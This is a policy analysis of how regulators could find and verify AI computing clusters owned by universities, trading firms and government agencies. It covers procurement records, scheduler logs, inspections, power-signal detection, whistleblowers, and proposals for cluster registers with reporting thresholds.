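Satellite images do not identify a data centre's owner. The name has to come from a permit, a land record or a company statement, and even then it may belong to a landlord or a finance company.

A cluster's user is often harder to identify than its owner. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the chips at one of the best-documented sites in the catalogue. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI explains that AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies, often under secret arrangements, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much of it they use.

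Satellite images can show signs that computers are running, such as turning fans, water vapour and sometimes heat, but they cannot show the workload. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows its cooling systems and substations. The image's pixels are 3.5 metres across, small enough to pick out individual pieces of large equipment. But an AI cluster of the same size would have much the same kinds of equipment and give off similar heat, as would a supercomputer without AI chips, such as China's LineShine.

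### Clusters on campuses, factory sites and military bases

Epoch AI's method works best when a building has its own cooling, generators and substation. A cluster held by an organization other than a licensed AI developer may share all three with other buildings. A university might cool its machine room from the same plant as its laboratories, and a carmaker might put its cluster beside a paint shop that uses far more power. Military bases often have generators and substations whether or not they hold a cluster. Counting the cooling fans at such a site gives an upper limit on the power used by the whole site, which may be many times what the cluster uses.

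Suppose a university campus uses 20 megawatts during the day and 12 at night, and a new 2-megawatt machine room raises those totals to 22 and 14. An analyst with hourly records might notice that the load had risen by the same amount at all hours. That would be a reasonable sign of new computers, though a new cold store or a laboratory with constant ventilation could produce the same pattern. If the university added the computers a few at a time while replacing old equipment elsewhere, the records might show no visible step. With only yearly totals, the analyst would see a rise of perhaps 12%, which a new building or a hot summer could partly explain.

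Among the known clusters, Tesla's Cortex, at an estimated 66,000 H100-equivalents, is big enough for this kind of analysis. If built with H100s, it would need nearly 100 megawatts of IT power. Texas A&M's planned 760 chips would need only about 1.1 megawatts, less power than two of the sites that Clymer's program missed. The trading firm's 10,000 chips would probably be detectable in their own building if somebody had a reason to examine it. If the firm rented space in a larger data centre, the building would be easy to find, but analysts could not use its cooling equipment or total electricity use to distinguish the firm's chips from those of other tenants.

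## What owners' records, inspections and staff can show about use

The organisation running a cluster usually has records that help show what the cluster computes. Satellite images and monthly electricity records cannot show this. Universities and public agencies publish some of their records, and shared research clusters log the jobs they run. A trading firm may keep equally good records, but outsiders can't normally see them.

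### Records of purchases and equipment

A public body that buys a cluster usually leaves records of the purchase. A budget or grant award shows that it has the money, a tender describes what it wants, and a contract notice names the supplier and price. An equipment inventory is better evidence than any of these because it lists what arrived.

From one paragraph of committee minutes, a regulator could learn who owns a cluster, which chips it has, how many there are and roughly when they would be in use. In *Research Computing Advisory Working Group*, Deumens (2026) recorded in June that the University of Florida had received 360 Nvidia RTX 6000 Blackwell GPUs in 45 servers and would start testing them.

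Private organisations can choose what to disclose. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has been fairly open. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) reports an expansion to 1,144 GPUs, including 424 new H200s. A private trading firm has less reason to publicise a purchase. But 10,000 H100s at about $31,000 each would be worth $310 million, so the firm will still have invoices, an insurance policy and an asset register. The tax authority may see that sum when the firm claims depreciation, but confidentiality rules may stop it from telling an AI regulator.

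Records of rented computing are harder to use. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Cloud Procurement Practices* that agencies and the White House budget office had relied on imprecise data about cloud purchases.

#### US federal inventories

Until recently, the US government had rules that could have supported a list of its own data centres. *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (Martorana, 2025) set requirements for 24 large agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments. The requirements covered single rooms as well as whole buildings, and high-performance computers as well as ordinary servers. They also covered sites that contractors ran for an agency, which probably included the national laboratories. They did not cover most commercial cloud data centres.

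Agencies had to notify the budget office and two congressional committees of planning decisions about any new data centre that qualified as a major acquisition. They also had to report on their compliance, and the public could download their answers from the CIO Council's *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* page. The requirements covered areas such as security, energy use and reliability, but did not require agencies to count AI chips.

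The agencies wrote these answers themselves. One entry in the CIO Council's *FDCEA Compliance Info July 2025 Reporting* (2025) states that nearly every data centre followed the standard process for managing physical security risks. GAO later found that only four of the 21 agencies with data centres had fully met the wider security requirement, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* (2026). The two statements concern different things, so both may be true. But GAO also found that agencies' documents did not always support what they had reported about automated monitoring, which is a good reason to have someone else check agencies' answers.

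The requirements expired on 30 September 2026. GAO has asked Congress to consider renewing or replacing the law behind them.

A separate federal inventory lists what agencies use AI for. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI used in national-security systems, in intelligence agencies or, generally, for basic or applied research. A civilian agency would probably have to list AI it used in its public forecasts, but a national laboratory might not have to list a large scientific model it trained, because the work would count as research.

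Martorana's guidance lists no exemption for national-security systems, although the law behind it may allow waivers. The 24 agencies do not include the CIA.

### How a shared cluster allocates its time

Researchers on a shared cluster usually need permission to use it and then have to wait their turn. Under the Kempner Institute's rules, for example, faculty apply each year for access for their lab staff and file a short annual report on the projects they ran, with links to any publications, code and data.

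Most jobs go into a queue, where software gives lower priority to groups that have recently used a lot of computing time. A project that needs many GPUs for a fixed period must apply for a reservation, and a committee reviews the application. Once the results are ready, the researchers must release the model's weights, code and data. Under a related scheme, Harvard faculty can apply for up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*.

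National centres hold more formal competitions. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards time on the leading machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne after peer review, and publishes each project's title, lead researcher and allocated hours. Anyone can look up who received a very large allocation and what they planned to do with it.

These procedures still depend partly on trust. The Kempner Institute's *Cluster Usage Policies* ask users to submit jobs in good faith. Staff monitor whether jobs comply with the rules, but mainly to make sure everyone gets a fair share of the cluster.

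### Finding a training run in a log

A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to free computers. Many research clusters use one named SLURM. For each job it can record the user, the project, the number of chips, and the start and end times. From these, a regulator can estimate the computation by rearranging the training-time formula:

total FLOP ≈ chips × hours × 3,600 × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved

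At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The table applies this rate to three invented log entries. The second entry is the size of the largest Harvard award, assuming H100s.

| Job | H100s | Hours | Chip-hours | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 8 | 50 | 400 | 6 × 10^20 |
| One-month award | 64 | 720 | 46,080 | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| Two-month reservation | 2,000 | 1,440 | 2.88 million | 4.1 × 10^24 |

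The third job stands out because very few scientific projects need 2,000 chips for two months. It could have trained a model that needed slightly more computation than DeepSeek-V3.

The method works fairly well on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million GPU-hours, which gives 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20% above the published estimate. The result is higher because DeepSeek's chips, like those used for Apertus, averaged less than 40% of their rated speed. An error of that size matters only for a run close to a legal threshold.

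A long training run rarely appears as one entry in a cluster's job records. Schedulers often limit how long a job can last, and hardware failures interrupt training, so developers save their progress and restart. A regulator should add up all the jobs in a project before deciding whether the project was large.

The log does not show what the chips were calculating. The recipients of the one-month award could have used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 1.6 trillion tokens, or one with 70 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens. They could also have used it to run a climate simulation, or to answer questions with a model that someone else had trained. The log also would not show how capable a finished model was or who had a copy.

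Published totals are much less useful than the log. Columbia University's *Minutes SRCPAC Meeting Spring 2026* (2026) report that the university's researchers had run 344 jobs on the first machine of Empire AI, New York's shared computing project, taking 4,428 hours and using 3,731 GPUs. Columbia's published hardware details list only 192 GPUs in the machine, so the 3,731 must be the sum over all the jobs. The average job used about 11 GPUs for 13 hours. If every job matched that average, the total was about 48,000 GPU-hours, or 7 × 10^22 FLOP. If one job on all 192 GPUs took up nearly all the hours, it was about 850,000 GPU-hours, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The second case is very unlikely with 43 accounts sharing the time, but ruling it out would require the log's individual entries.

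### Cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep records on their customers and check whether customers' accounts of their work are true. The companies could also protect models from theft and cut off customers who break the rules.

Suppose a customer has declared that it is training several small models. The provider knows from its bills how many chips the customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the computation. It can also check power use and traffic between the chips. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, regularly exchanging data with each other but sending little to the internet. If the pattern doesn't match the declaration, the provider asks for an explanation and can refer the case to the regulator.

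One program that Heim and colleagues cite distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that this result may not hold in real data centres, where the work is more varied, and that a 5% error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that nobody had systematically tested such programs on customers who try to mislead them.

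Checking what data a customer used, or which model it trained, is even harder. Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot currently check these things without looking at the customer's code and data. Some newer chips can run work in a protected area and produce a signed statement about it, which might one day let a customer prove such details without revealing anything else about the work.

The paper overstates how many chips a training run of 10^26 operations needs, and its figure should be corrected before anyone uses it to decide which customers to watch. It gives 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their rated speed, but by the training-time formula, about 38,000 would be enough.

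#### Could a university computing centre do this?

A university computing centre could easily keep the records, since its scheduler already keeps them. It may also understand the work better than a cloud company. Kempner's engineers can help write and review the code for large projects, so they would often know a model's size and the data it was trained on, which a cloud company normally can't access.

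The centre is a less convincing verifier because it belongs to the organisation it would check. At Kempner, the institute's directors, its investigators and the faculty who helped pay for the machine receive 70% of the ordinary computing time. The institute also decides which large projects go ahead, and benefits when they succeed. Cloud companies also have a conflict of interest because their customers pay them, but they can lose one customer and stay in business.

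A legal duty could make the university's role more credible. The head of the computing centre could sign the yearly figures personally, and a regulator could check a few of them against the original logs. This seems adequate for a university whose users publish their work, but weaker for a confidential project with an industrial partner, where fewer people would see the results.

#### Owners with no other users

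The trading firm has no outside provider, so it would keep records on itself. Heim and colleagues compare AI companies in this position to corporations that run their own banks, and suggest closer supervision, whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

An outside auditor might fill part of the gap. The firm probably already pays accountants to check its books, and it could also pay technical auditors to check its chip count and logs. Because the firm would choose and pay these auditors, the regulator would need to set standards for them, as with accountants.

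A government agency that is the only user of its cluster has a similar problem. A contractor may run the cluster, but it may not want to report the agency, its client. The agency's inspector general is usually more independent.

### Inspections and workload checks

Inspectors can already visit a declared site, count the chips and install cameras to watch for removals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could start physical inspections immediately, but that most of the technical methods it reviews need years of research. It also argues that greater access can often make up for missing technology. This is encouraging for national regulators, because an inspector with a legal right to enter a building can ask for the logs and question the staff.

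*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how inspectors could test an owner's account of its work. The owner declares its jobs and saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspectors pick one saved copy, repeat the training from there and check whether the result matches the next copy. They also check that the declared jobs account for roughly all the computing the cluster could have done, since a large gap might include an undeclared run.

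Repeating even a small sample takes a lot of computing. Repeating one percent of the two-month job in the table would take 28,800 chip-hours, or about 19 days on 64 H100s. The inspectors would also need a secure cluster that the owner trusted with its data. Researchers have not yet solved all the technical problems.

#### Reading power and network signals

A power meter may give a quicker indication that a cluster is training a model. In most large training runs, the chips all work on one step, exchange results and begin the next, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The program needs only a site-wide meter that takes at least two readings a second.

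On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective evasion tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, an operator using that evasion needed roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model.

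These are strong results for such a cheap device, but they may not transfer well to a university. Kimpson and colleagues compared training with inference, which means running a finished model. A research cluster also runs simulations, some of which also advance in regular steps, and dozens of jobs may overlap in the site's total power use. The trading firm's power use might be easier to interpret if its cluster usually ran one large job at a time.

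*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into a real H200 to try to check whether the chip is doing what its owner declared. Sensors on individual chips could separate jobs that a site-wide meter would mix together, but somebody would have to install and protect them inside the machines.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could later use this evidence to check the owner's declarations. The method does not help find undeclared clusters.

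Inspectors could also review the training methods and data used on monitored clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers this as a way to check, for example, whether a developer had broken a limit on AI-generated training text. Such reviews would reveal far more about a model than power readings could, but they would also be far more intrusive.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
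|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Number and type of chips at a known site | Available now |
| Cameras | Whether anyone removes chips between visits | Available now |
| Scheduler logs | Chips and hours for each project | Available where owners keep them |
| Site power meter | Whether a large training run is probably under way | Tested in simulation |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared job | Early measurements on real hardware |
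| Network records | Evidence for checking declared work | Research proposal |
| Repeating part of a run | Whether the declared training produced the declared model | Needs more research and a trusted cluster |

A regulator could learn a good deal about how most outside holders use their clusters from the first three rows. The later rows matter more when the regulator has reason to think an owner is lying.

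### What staff can reveal

People who work with a cluster may know its purpose even if they have never seen the logs. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre depends on researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers. A technician could tell an inspector that the firm had added a second hall, and a researcher could say whether the firm was training a language model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the authorities. If the trading firm declared that it used its chips only to predict prices, an engineer working there on a general language model would know this was false. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, so an employer could not easily cut off contact. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage people to come forward.

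Interviews are similar, except that inspectors choose whom to ask. They can check several people's answers for contradictions. Both methods need little new technology, and governments have long used them in other fields. Nobody knows how reliable they would be for AI clusters, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

A large AI company probably has enough staff that someone would report a serious violation to the regulator. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a serious violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. For a team of 20 at a trading firm, it would be about 18%. Colleagues influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but a small, well-paid team is less likely to produce a whistleblower. AI systems that take over engineering work may shrink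 such teams further.

Employees also need a rule that they can report a firm for breaking. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but only at frontier developers. An engineer at a firm below the training threshold might have general protection for reporting illegal conduct. But where no law requires the firm to declare its cluster, failing to declare it is not illegal, so that protection may not cover an engineer who reports it.

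### Classified government clusters

Some government clusters are publicly known even though the work done on them is secret. The US government uses El Capitan mainly for classified nuclear weapons research, but the machine's owner, location and approximate size are public. For other clusters, outsiders may find only a construction contract, a large power supply or a line in a budget. The US government publishes its total intelligence spending each year, but not how much of it goes to computers.

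People inside government can learn much more. In the United States, the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces, intelligence and spending can demand classified briefings, and they receive budget details that the public does not. They could ask how many AI chips an agency owns and whether it has trained a large model. But committee members have many other subjects to cover and few technical staff, so they may not know what to ask.

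Inspectors general work inside agencies and can examine records and sites directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that its inspector general regularly audits whether its data centre complies with physical security standards. These audits give an independent official access to the building, but they cover physical security rather than what the computers do. Auditors would need both a security clearance and experience with AI to check a training run.

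Government auditors' independence is limited in the most sensitive areas. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's audit on national-security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. GAO can audit many defence programmes, but has weaker powers to obtain records about intelligence activities. Intelligence employees can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees.

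A civilian AI regulator would probably have to rely on these bodies. An inspector general could count an agency's chips, read its logs and confirm to the regulator that it had done so, without revealing where any cluster is or what it is for. The public would know that someone independent had looked but could not verify the findings, and foreign governments would have even less reason to believe them.

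### Privacy and academic freedom

Job logs show which student ran which job and when, and a job's name may reveal an unpublished idea. A government that could read the logs might learn that a laboratory was studying a politically awkward subject. Researchers who expect this may avoid such subjects, even if no official ever objects.

In response to privacy concerns, Heim and colleagues argue that their proposal covers only very large users, mostly companies, and that privacy law generally protects people more than businesses. This is less reassuring for a university, where a large project may involve only one professor and a few students. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers keep most records themselves and contact the authorities only when they reasonably suspect a violation. A university could do the same and send the regulator only project totals, with names and job titles removed.

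A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would leave out nearly all academic work. Reaching it takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% of rated speed, and the largest Harvard award provides less than 7% of that. A committee would usually have reviewed the few projects above the threshold already, and Harvard's Kempner Institute would require its projects to publish their models and code eventually.

Publishing a finished model is different from having to explain an unfinished one to the state. The academic-freedom objection therefore seems strong against letting inspectors read research code or training data without a specific reason, but fairly weak against reporting how many chips were used and for how many hours. A regulator that needed to see more could be required to get approval from a judge or an independent panel first, and the university could have a right to appeal.

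The trading firm would object for commercial reasons, because its code may be worth more than its chips. An inspector could begin with the chip count, the log and a power meter, none of which reveals how the firm trades. If these suggested that the firm was training a large language model, the inspector would have a reason to ask for that project's training records and would not need to see the trading code.

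## Proposals to register every large cluster

Logs, inspections and power meters only help with clusters that a regulator already knows about. To find the rest, several recent proposals would place duties on anyone who holds enough AI chips, whatever the chips are for. Most come from people who want to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. These proposals therefore combine a register with strict limits on training, though a government could adopt the register alone.

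Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements, seven of which include a record of where chips are. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, would also move chips into monitored buildings.

### Triggers from 16 to 1,000 chips

Three of the eight proposals set a size at which controls apply to a cluster. The table converts each threshold into an equivalent number of H100s, based on their 16-bit speed. The training times assume the chips run at 40% of that speed.

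| Proposal | Trigger | H100s | What crossing it means | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the trigger | Covers 500 H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher draft | 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 16 | Reporting and monitoring | 5 years | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | Licence | 290 days | Yes |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | Licence, in the form of repeated permission to compute | 29 days | No |

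All three are far below the 10^20 FLOP/s at which the 2024 US draft rule would have required a report.

*A Narrow Path* is a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI. Besides the licence, Koopmanschap and Barten list a prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s, but they do not say whether it applies to owning a cluster that fast or only to using it for AI. If it applies to owning one, Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, with 10,752 chips, would be slightly over the limit, and the trading firm with 10,000 H100s would be slightly under it.

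Anthony Aguirre's proposal, *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, works mainly through chip makers. In the example in its appendixes, the US government would require manufacturers to build controls into their hardware and software within about a year. A fast-networked cluster above a set threshold would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's activity. The governor could license a fixed amount of computation at a time and could stop a model by withholding the next permission. The chips' custodian would also report to a federal agency the total computation the chips had performed.

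Under Aguirre's proposal, a regulator would see how heavily each owner used its chips, which a one-off declaration of size would not show. But a climate laboratory might need permission to keep its simulations running, which is a lot to ask of an owner that trains no AI models. The proposal would also work less well for chips already in use. Aguirre suggests that software updates could add many of the controls, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install them. Koopmanschap and Barten identify no method in the proposal for finding hidden clusters.

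### What the Scher draft counts as a cluster

Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as a set of chips whose combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same jobs over any network. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, and very few individuals own 16 H100s, so the definition should not cover hobbyists.

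The definition would cover some small groups of chips. Ten H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, would exceed the memory limit even though they compute no faster than ten H100s. The definition also doesn't mention owners, so three eight-chip servers in one campus building could count as one cluster even if they belonged to three professors who each thought they were well below the limit.

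The definition closes some gaps in the 2024 US rule, which counted only machines with links above 300 gigabits per second. Under the Scher draft, two halls of chips on one site would count together even if the connection between them were slow. Small sites that pooled their chips over the internet would count too, but an inspector would first have to discover that they were working together.

### How the draft would build its register

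Every holder of a cluster above the reporting threshold would have to report it to their own government. Within 120 days, the government would send the treaty's technical body a register listing the location, type, number and network links of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require the technical body's approval and 14 days' notice from the government. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

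Officials would compare owners' reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company had bought 200 chips and reported none, inspectors could ask where they were. The comparison should work well for owners who bought new servers directly, but less well for those who bought used chips through a broker.

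The draft calls for registering the largest clusters first. They can reach a training limit soonest and are the easiest to find. The next table gives the draft's deadlines and its ratings of how useful each method would be to a government searching its own territory.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deadline* | *Day 1* | *Day 1* | *Day 10* | *Day 100* | *Year 2* |
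| Mandatory reporting | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales records | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | Somewhat | – | – | – |
| Payments for handing chips over | – | – | Somewhat | Very | Very |
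| Black-market monitoring | – | – | Somewhat | Very | Very |
| Undercover operations | – | – | – | Very | Very |
| Location tracking by firmware | – | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These ratings are Scher and colleagues' judgements, and no government has tried the methods together on AI chips. The rating for mandatory reporting seems too high for small clusters. An honest owner's report is as useful for a cluster of 16 chips as for one of 100,000, but the government has fewer ways to catch the owner of a small cluster who doesn't report.

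The draft also rates methods that foreign governments could use to check that a country has declared everything. It rates whistleblowers as very useful for clusters of every size, since a foreign inspector has few other ways to discover a secret project. It leaves out undercover operations because they would infringe another country's sovereignty. It rates sales records as very useful for clusters as small as 16 chips, which is higher than its rating for the domestic search. This is odd because, according to the draft, foreign inspectors would see only samples of those records.

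The deadlines also conflict. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to locate every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility, but the timetable appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Two years seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding those below 100 may become quite difficult.

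They also calculate that most chips would enter the register quickly, even though most clusters would take longer. The calculation assumes that cluster sizes follow a distribution fitted to Pilz and colleagues' dataset. That dataset misses most of the world's capacity and excludes small clusters by design, so it is a weak basis for estimating how many chips are in small clusters. They are probably still right that most chips would enter quickly, because a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

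### A university with 500 H100-equivalents

Suppose a university owns 500 H100 chips, worth about $15.5 million. They would be hard to detect by satellite, and no US rule in force requires the university to report them.

Under the Scher draft, the university would have to report its cluster on the first day. If it wanted security or performance updates for its chips, it would also have to install location-tracking software. Officials would have until day 100 to bring the cluster under monitoring. This should be easy, because the server maker would have a record of the sale and, according to the draft, data on academic purchases should be readily available.

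The draft would usually let data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, with cameras and inspectors added, but it would move clusters below 1,000 to a manageable number of secure sites. Alps could probably stay in place, but Texas A&M's planned 760 chips would have to move. The draft is less clear about clusters of between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The university would still own the chips and could use them over a network. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. The change would be small for many researchers, but it would be harder for a medical school whose patient records cannot leave the campus, or for a laboratory that produces more data each day than its internet connection can carry. The university would also be left with an empty machine room after paying for its cooling and power.

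Governments could reduce the burden of moving a cluster by buying the chips or subsidising electricity at the new site. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Members of the draft treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China, would fund its regular budget, which would pay for the technical body. The draft doesn't settle who would pay to move a university's servers.

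#### Limits on training

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an amount of computation that would take the university's whole cluster about 58 days. It would allow runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. For runs between those limits, the technical body would have to receive all the training code and data in advance, and both a US and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing at the site. These runs could use only methods on an approved list.

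The university's cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 14 hours. A Harvard researcher who used a one-month award of 64 H100s for a single training run would pass that level in less than five days. The draft would therefore put foreign inspectors in charge of fairly ordinary academic projects unless the technical body made an exception. The body could exempt activities such as safety testing and medical technology, but the draft has no general exemption for universities.

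These limits serve the treaty's aim of halting progress towards superintelligence, but a register does not depend on them. Scher and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which the United States and China start by tracking chips at home and making limited declarations, then confidentially exchange data-centre locations and capacities each year, and later adopt binding limits. A government that only wanted to know who owned large clusters could stop after the first step.

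### Proposals from 2026

*AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a "Plan A" by which the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips.

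This proposal would reveal more than most existing rules do. A Texas trading firm that bought 10,000 chips would have to register as a buyer, and if it kept them in a rented building, the building's operator would have to register too. The post names Google as an example of a buyer but gives no minimum purchase, so it is unclear whether a university department that bought one server would have to register.

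The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed broader laws on AI. It would also make the Energy Department publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including its energy use and "all financial vehicles" involved in operating it. The financial details could help identify owners who use leasing companies, but the reports would not have to include the number of chips.

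The bill applies regardless of who owns the site. A data centre counts if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts, enough for about 14,000 H100s with overheads, and it has either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack would need that much power. A smaller site also counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The university might therefore be unable to upgrade its 500 chips, depending on how officials interpret "at scale".

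The Energy Department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but the bill does not require owners to report their clusters, so officials would still have to find each one. ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, opposes banning new data centres. Leahy and Alfour object in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a ban doesn't directly address the risks and that someone could still build dangerous AI under one.

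Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, states that no "person or entity" could develop superintelligence and that work on advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. This wording would apply equally to universities, trading firms and AI companies. The agency would monitor the most advanced AI systems throughout their development, but the summary does not mention a register of clusters or any duty to report chips. Without either, the agency might not know which outside holders to monitor. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

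Diplomats have not yet produced an international plan for registering clusters either. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed topics are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. Negotiators could include a register under disclosure or independent checks, but the government has not announced one.

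### How low to set the trigger

A reporting trigger of 1,000 H100-equivalents would cover every outside cluster of known size in this report except Texas A&M's. It would also have covered High-Flyer's second cluster before the fund created DeepSeek. Lowering the trigger to 100 would add Texas A&M and many other universities. A cluster of 100 H100s would take most of a year to perform 10^24 FLOP, while Texas A&M's 760 chips would take about 38 days.

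A registration threshold of 16 chips makes sense mainly as part of a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose it so that anyone with unmonitored chips would need two years to reach that limit, even using 8-bit numbers at 50% of rated speed. For a national register without such a ban, a threshold between 100 and 1,000 chips seems a better starting point. It would cover the clusters most likely to matter without requiring every laboratory with a few servers to report.

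Any fixed trigger will become out of date. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a register's threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 110 after two years to cover the same capability. The 16-chip trigger would have to fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), by the law firm Cravath, raises the same concern about legal definitions based on FLOP.

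Faster chips cause the opposite problem, because they push more ordinary equipment over a fixed limit. The Scher draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is 253,184 TPP. A single server with eight Nvidia B200s has 288,000 TPP, so a department could exceed the limit by buying one machine.

The proposals differ in how they deal with thresholds becoming outdated. Keep the Future Human would let an international agency lower its limits on computation as algorithms improved. Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the size of a covered cluster in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require the executive council's agreement. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, to stop the computation required for training from falling. A country that only wanted a register could avoid such a severe restriction by reviewing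 its threshold every year and accepting that some small clusters would stay outside it.

Owners could also try to stay below a registration threshold by splitting up their chips. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warns that training across several locations might avoid rules written for a single data centre. A law could instead count all the chips that one organisation controls, wherever they are. A trading firm could then not avoid registration by dividing 10,000 chips among 20 buildings, but several firms could still avoid it by secretly working together.

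### Burden, penalties and research

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A with US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. These rules have not made Xanax expensive or turned the country into a surveillance state. According to the post, chip regulation would raise prices by perhaps a few percent. It would also move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of US industries for regulatory annoyance to the 95th, a rough guess that combines estimates from the blogger, a chip expert and an AI model.

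The comparison is less reassuring for universities than for factories, because universities are more like the pharmacies and doctors. The post concedes that the medicine rules are extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. A 3% price rise would cost the university with 500 chips about $465,000, probably more than the staff time for a yearly report.

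Who pays matters most when a proposal requires more than reporting. A university can list its chips cheaply, but guarding them against cyberattack, hosting inspectors or moving them to another site could cost far more. A fair rule would make the government pay for everything except the reporting when the owner is a university or another public body. A trading firm could reasonably pay for its own inspections.

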